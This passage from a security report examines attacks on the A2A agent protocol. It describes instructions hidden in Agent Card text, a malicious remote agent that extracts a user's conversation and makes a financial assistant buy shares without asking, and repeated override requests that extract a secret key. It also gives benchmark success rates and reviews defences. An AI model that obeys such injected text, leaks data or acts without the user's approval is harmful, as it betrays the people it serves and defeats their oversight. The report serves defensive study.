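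Relying on existing standards also brings back some of the work that A2A was meant to remove. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that before an agent can call a partner's agent, someone usually has to register it with the partner's login service and exchange a secret, and repeat this for each pairing of agent and partner. AGNTCY offers its own identity service, so it has an interest in highlighting this gap, but its description of the message format is easy to confirm. A card can list the permissions each skill needs, but a request has no field for the skill being requested, so a gateway cannot enforce those permissions without interpreting free text.

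The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lotfi and colleagues would accept a standard extension to A2A in place of a new core field, and their token reuses OAuth. A2A lacks an agreement on which token to use, where to put it and when an agent must refuse a request without one. The rule on refusal matters most, because a dishonest booking agent could leave out an optional token.

### The maintainers' response

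Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity weaknesses to the project and proposed repairs. The steering committee has responded and is working with them on the specification, but they do not say which findings the committee accepts. Meanwhile, the Python toolkit has begun recording who owns a task, and Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released* announces a permission check for messages that refer to an earlier task.

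In August 2026 the current specification was still 1.0.1, released in May, according to AGNTCY, despite the Java toolkit's 1.2 version number. A working draft does address authorisations that extend beyond their purpose. It requires that an agent not assume that a credential obtained while a task is paused also covers later messages on that task, unless the agent's own implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension specifies that it does. The draft also leaves the credential's scope, lifetime and revocation to those three.

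## Attacks tested in experiments and Agent Cards found on the public web

The weaknesses above follow from A2A's rules, but an attacker can also mislead the language model that reads what other agents send, without exploiting those rules. Prompt injection can reach a client agent through the text of an Agent Card, which the client reads before it sends any task, or through the messages that a remote agent sends during a task. Researchers have tried both routes, mostly on demonstration systems, and one team has searched the public web for suspicious cards.

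### Instructions in an Agent Card

A client agent's model may read every available card alongside the user's request, with no reliable way to tell a description from an instruction.

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* is an early demonstration of one agent taking work meant for another. A security consultant set up four dummy agents, one of them a currency converter, and asked for the value of a pound in dollars. A rogue agent's card contained sweeping claims and a request for priority. The host's model identified the currency agent as the most appropriate but then chose the rogue. An attacker who had taken over one minor agent could use this trick to collect data from the whole system or return slightly wrong exchange rates. However, this was a single trial, and the rogue competed only against three agents with very plain cards.

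An Agent Card can also cause data theft. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning*, an article promoting a security testing product from Keysight, simulates a hotel booking. The host agent has tools for sending data to any web address and for running code. A user gives it a name, travel dates and payment card details. Because of instructions in a hotel agent's Agent Card, the host's model plans two steps. It first sends the whole booking to the attacker's address, then passes the task to the hotel agent as usual, so the user would have little reason to suspect anything. The article gives no success rate, and the theft depends on the host having a tool that can send data anywhere.

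An attacker may be able to influence which agent a model chooses through the wording of an Agent Card's description, without including any instructions. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 106 requests to book flights and a choice of cards. When they repeated one ticketing agent's description three times, the models chose that agent 89.6% of the time. The models chose a positively worded description over a negative one about 98% of the time, and still preferred the more positive one 84% of the time when the two were closer in tone. These are old models, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. Honest companies also write long, positive descriptions, so a filter that blocked such descriptions would block legitimate agents too.

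### Instructions sent during a task

A remote agent often has good reason to ask questions, as the hotel's agent did when the traveller's request had no dates. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, showed how a dishonest agent could exploit this. In the attack, which Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling, the remote agent adds its own instructions between the client's request and the final answer, and can adapt them to each of the client's replies.

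Both of Unit 42's demonstrations used a financial assistant as the client and a malicious research assistant as the remote agent:

- **Data theft.** A user looked up an investment portfolio, then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant delegated the news request. The research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed the user's earlier conversation, its own system instructions and the details of its tools.
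- **Unrequested purchase.** The research assistant presented extra steps as part of processing a news request. The financial assistant followed them and bought 10 shares without asking the user. This demonstration assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the assistant had.

The research assistant still delivered the news. The researchers could see the extra exchanges in a developer's interface, but an ordinary chatbot would probably show only the final answer.

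Unit 42 gave no success rates and had not seen such an attack in the wild. It attributed the problem to the trust between agents rather than to A2A itself, and expected it in any protocol that keeps a conversation going. The risk is lower when one administrator controls every agent.

A small experiment by Qiao and colleagues supports the concern about long conversations. They told an agent built on Llama 3 8B, a small model, to keep a key secret. A single request to ignore that rule failed in all five trials, but repeating the request up to 15 times worked in three of five. The attacker was a user rather than a remote agent.

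At least one article has since reported a similar attack outside a demonstration. In August, Antipov (2026) reported in *«Агент против агента»* that one AI bot had deceived another and almost compromised a Google code repository. The article's tags include prompt injection and Google's Agent Development Kit, but not A2A.

### Six attacks on the official sample system

Li, Chu and colleagues (*A2ASecBench*, 2026) measured attack success rates on a larger scale. They built a system from the A2A project's official samples, in which a host agent passes work to three remote agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash. They adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance, with 100 test cases per domain for most attacks. The attack success rate is the share of trials that met the criterion in the third column. The last column gives the range of this rate across the three domains after they added NVIDIA's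 NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter for language model applications.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What counts as success | Success rate | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Adds altered copies of a genuine card | The client does not pick the genuine card | About 82% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Runs an agent that behaves differently from its card | The system does not notice | 100% | Not tested |
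| Half-open task flooding | Starts many tasks and never supplies the missing information | Paused tasks exceed a limit | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | Requests two results that each depend on the other | The system times out without an answer | 100% | 66–73% |
| Request forgery | Sends a link to a private address on the remote agent's side | A marker string from that address comes back | 100% | 23–48% |
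| Script injection | Returns a document that contains a script | The document reaches the client with a marker string in it | 100% | 91–94% |

The filter worked best against request forgery, probably because a private address is easy to recognise. Flooding is much harder to spot in a single message. One test request asks for cheap accommodation near Bangkok airport, as any traveller might, and is harmful only when sent a great many times. Li and colleagues also placed the filter between the user and the system, where it could not see the messages between agents.

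These success rates are a poor guide to how the attacks would fare against a well-defended system, because Li and colleagues tested code that lacked protections its publishers recommend. The A2A Project's *a2a samples* page describes the code as a demonstration and warns developers to treat cards, messages, artifacts and task statuses from outside agents as untrusted.

Under some of the criteria, an attack also counts as successful before it has done any harm. In the script test, the document only has to reach the client, and no browser has to run the script. The cloaking result is more convincing because the researchers measured damage. With one dishonest agent in the system, the score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. The scores fell even though the dishonest agent labelled its output as fabricated.

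The spoofing result is the weakest. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, had to find one genuine card among ten fakes, and they failed 82% of the time on average. Random choice would fail about 91% of the time, so the models did slightly better than guessing. With three fakes they failed 76% of the time, against 75% for guessing. Many of the fakes contained nothing that showed which card was real. One kind differed only in its version number, which was 1.0.1 instead of 1.0.0. Only one of the nine alterations described changed the agent's main web address, so a client that chose a card with any of the others would still have contacted the genuine server. The test mostly confirms that a model cannot establish a publisher's identity by comparing texts. A client could establish it by checking a signature from a key it already trusts.

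Li and colleagues also tried the attacks without A2A. Three of the attacks succeeded every time in a system built with LangGraph. On the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), a rival to A2A, spoofing succeeded in 98% of trials and the other five attacks succeeded in every trial. These results suggest that much of the problem comes from how developers build applications, though Li and colleagues call for a more secure protocol.

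### Tests on newer models

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models in October 2026: MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents could inspect files, use tools and write scripts to check what they received. The attacker was an ordinary participant with valid credentials. Each test compared an honest run of a business task with a run in which the attacker changed one thing.

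They also measured whether an attack that got past the first agent went on to cause harm. In one finance task, a coordinator asks a service whether a batch of payments has approval, and a payment operator then holds the batch or prepares it for submission. The attack takes effect if a misleading description makes the coordinator choose the wrong service. It causes harm only if the operator then acts on the false answer. The A2A results were:

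| Model | Attacks that took effect | Share of those that changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 98.1% | 84.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 99.9% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.6% | 82.8% |

Newer models therefore did not solve the problem, although later agents stopped about one in six attacks by checking the evidence, refusing to act without authorisation or testing a suspicious address themselves.

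The paper does not explain how it arrived at its exact A2A figures. It describes 325 pairs of runs for A2A, with 50 to 75 for each class of attack and one run of each version per model. With at most 75 pairs in a class, a single unfinished pair should lower the completion rate to 98.7% or less, yet the paper reports rates such as 99.5% and 99.8%. The ANP results do not have this problem. In addition, the same model ran the agents and judged the outcomes, so it could repeat its own mistakes.

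Among successful attacks that put a false claim in a returned result, about 90% changed the outcome on A2A, but only 7% to 19% did on ANP. As an explanation, Liu and colleagues suggest that ANP's login proves who sent a result without giving the sender authority over the decision. The same is true of A2A's login, so the difference may come from how they built the two test systems.

### Agent Cards on the public web

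These experiments cannot show how often real attackers use such methods. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for evidence by requesting an Agent Card from each of 36.1 million registered domains taken from a March 2026 index of the web. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

The true number of public cards is probably higher. The scan covered registered domains, so it could miss agents on subdomains and cards listed only in a registry. A valid card also had to have all eight required fields of version 1.0, and a strict check for them would exclude cards still in the 0.3 format.

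Two people labelled every card independently and agreed on 300 of the 310. After discussing the other 10, they classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and 1 as malicious. The labels describe only the text of each card, since nobody tested how the agents behaved.

The malicious card advertises a cryptocurrency analysis agent. Its marketing claims include an instruction for other agents to recommend it first for questions in its field. This resembles search-engine spam more than theft, and the scan found no card that both reviewers considered worse. The scan found no sign that card poisoning was common in early 2026, but attackers had little to gain from it because there were so few public agents.

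### Screening cards with a language model

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also built SECCARD, a filter that checks a card before the client agent reads it. It first confirms that the required fields are present. Fixed rules then flag problems such as hidden characters, private addresses, unsupported performance claims and skills that do not fit the agent's description. Finally, a separate language model assesses the meaning of the text. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that fools it cannot make it act. The fixed rules rated the cryptocurrency card only as suspicious, while the language models used for the final check recognised it as malicious.

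The researchers also tested the model judges without the fixed rules. For the main test, they took 60 benign cards from the web and made ten altered versions of each, one for each kind of attack. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. Nine models were tested on another 260 cards, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written to contain attacks. The share they caught ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo, a small open model, to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. Results varied even more for cards written to improve their own ranking, the only kind of attack confirmed on the public web. GPT-5.5 caught 86% of these, and two small models caught 17%.

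GPT-5.5 did less well on the real cards. It caught 25 of the 28 that the reviewers had labelled suspicious or malicious, and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones. It was therefore right about 64% of the 39 cards it flagged.

That share depends heavily on how common untrustworthy cards are. They made up 9% of this collection. If only 1 card in 1,000 were untrustworthy and the model's error rates stayed the same, screening 100,000 cards would give:

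```text
untrustworthy cards caught:  100    × 25/28  ≈    89
benign cards flagged:        99,900 × 14/282 ≈ 4,960
share of alarms that are right:  89 / (89 + 4,960) ≈ 1.8%
```

A reviewer would then have to check about 57 flagged cards to find one real problem. A model more cautious about flagging cards would reduce this work. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite caught 23 of the 28 untrustworthy cards and flagged only two benign ones, so about 10% of the cards it flagged would be real problems. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 28 untrustworthy cards and two false alarms.

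### Defences and what they leave open

The strongest protection against actions like the share purchase is to ask the user for confirmation through a channel that the model cannot influence. Unit 42 recommends that the software running the agent pause before any sensitive action and show a fixed confirmation screen or send a notification to the user's phone. Ordinary code enforces this step, so the model cannot skip it. Unit 42 did not measure how well this works, and users may approve requests out of habit. A confirmation step also would not have prevented the data theft, in which the assistant only answered questions. Limiting what an assistant can reveal and where its tools can send data would address that more directly.

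Unit 42 also suggests comparing each message from a remote agent with the user's original request and ending the conversation if the messages stray from that request. A request to buy shares during a search for news would stand out, but a dishonest agent can ask for private details in questions that seem relevant. Unit 42 reports no test results for this check.

Liu and colleagues tested a related defence, which checks whether an agent has the authority to influence a particular decision. For example, it may let a client read a result but not use it to approve a payment. In finance tasks on A2A with MiniMax-M3, the share of attacks that took effect fell from 90.9% to 48.2%. Of the attacks that took effect, the share that changed the outcome fell from 72.2% to 20.1%, so the share of all attacks that changed the outcome fell from roughly two in three to one in ten. The share of test pairs that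 ran to completion fell from 99.4% to 96.4%. The finance results have the same unexplained precision as the main A2A results, and the researchers did not measure the added cost or delay.

Preventing flooding and endless loops requires limits in ordinary code. Li and colleagues recommend, but did not test, a cap on each user's paused tasks, a maximum depth of delegation and a check for circular dependencies. An attacker with many accounts could get around a per-user cap, and a short time limit would cancel legitimate work, such as a booking that hotel staff confirm the next morning.

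Card screening is most practical for a company that works with a known group of partners. At GPT-5.5's error rate, screening 50 honest partners would produce two or three false alarms, which an employee could review in an afternoon. An agent that picks strangers from the open web would face far more false alarms and have to reject many honest agents or pass their cards to a person. Either way, the company needs to screen a card again whenever it changes, because a harmless card can later be replaced with a malicious one. Screening also cannot detect an agent that misbehaves despite having an honest-looking card. In Unit 42's demonstrations, for example, the attack began only after the client had sent its task.
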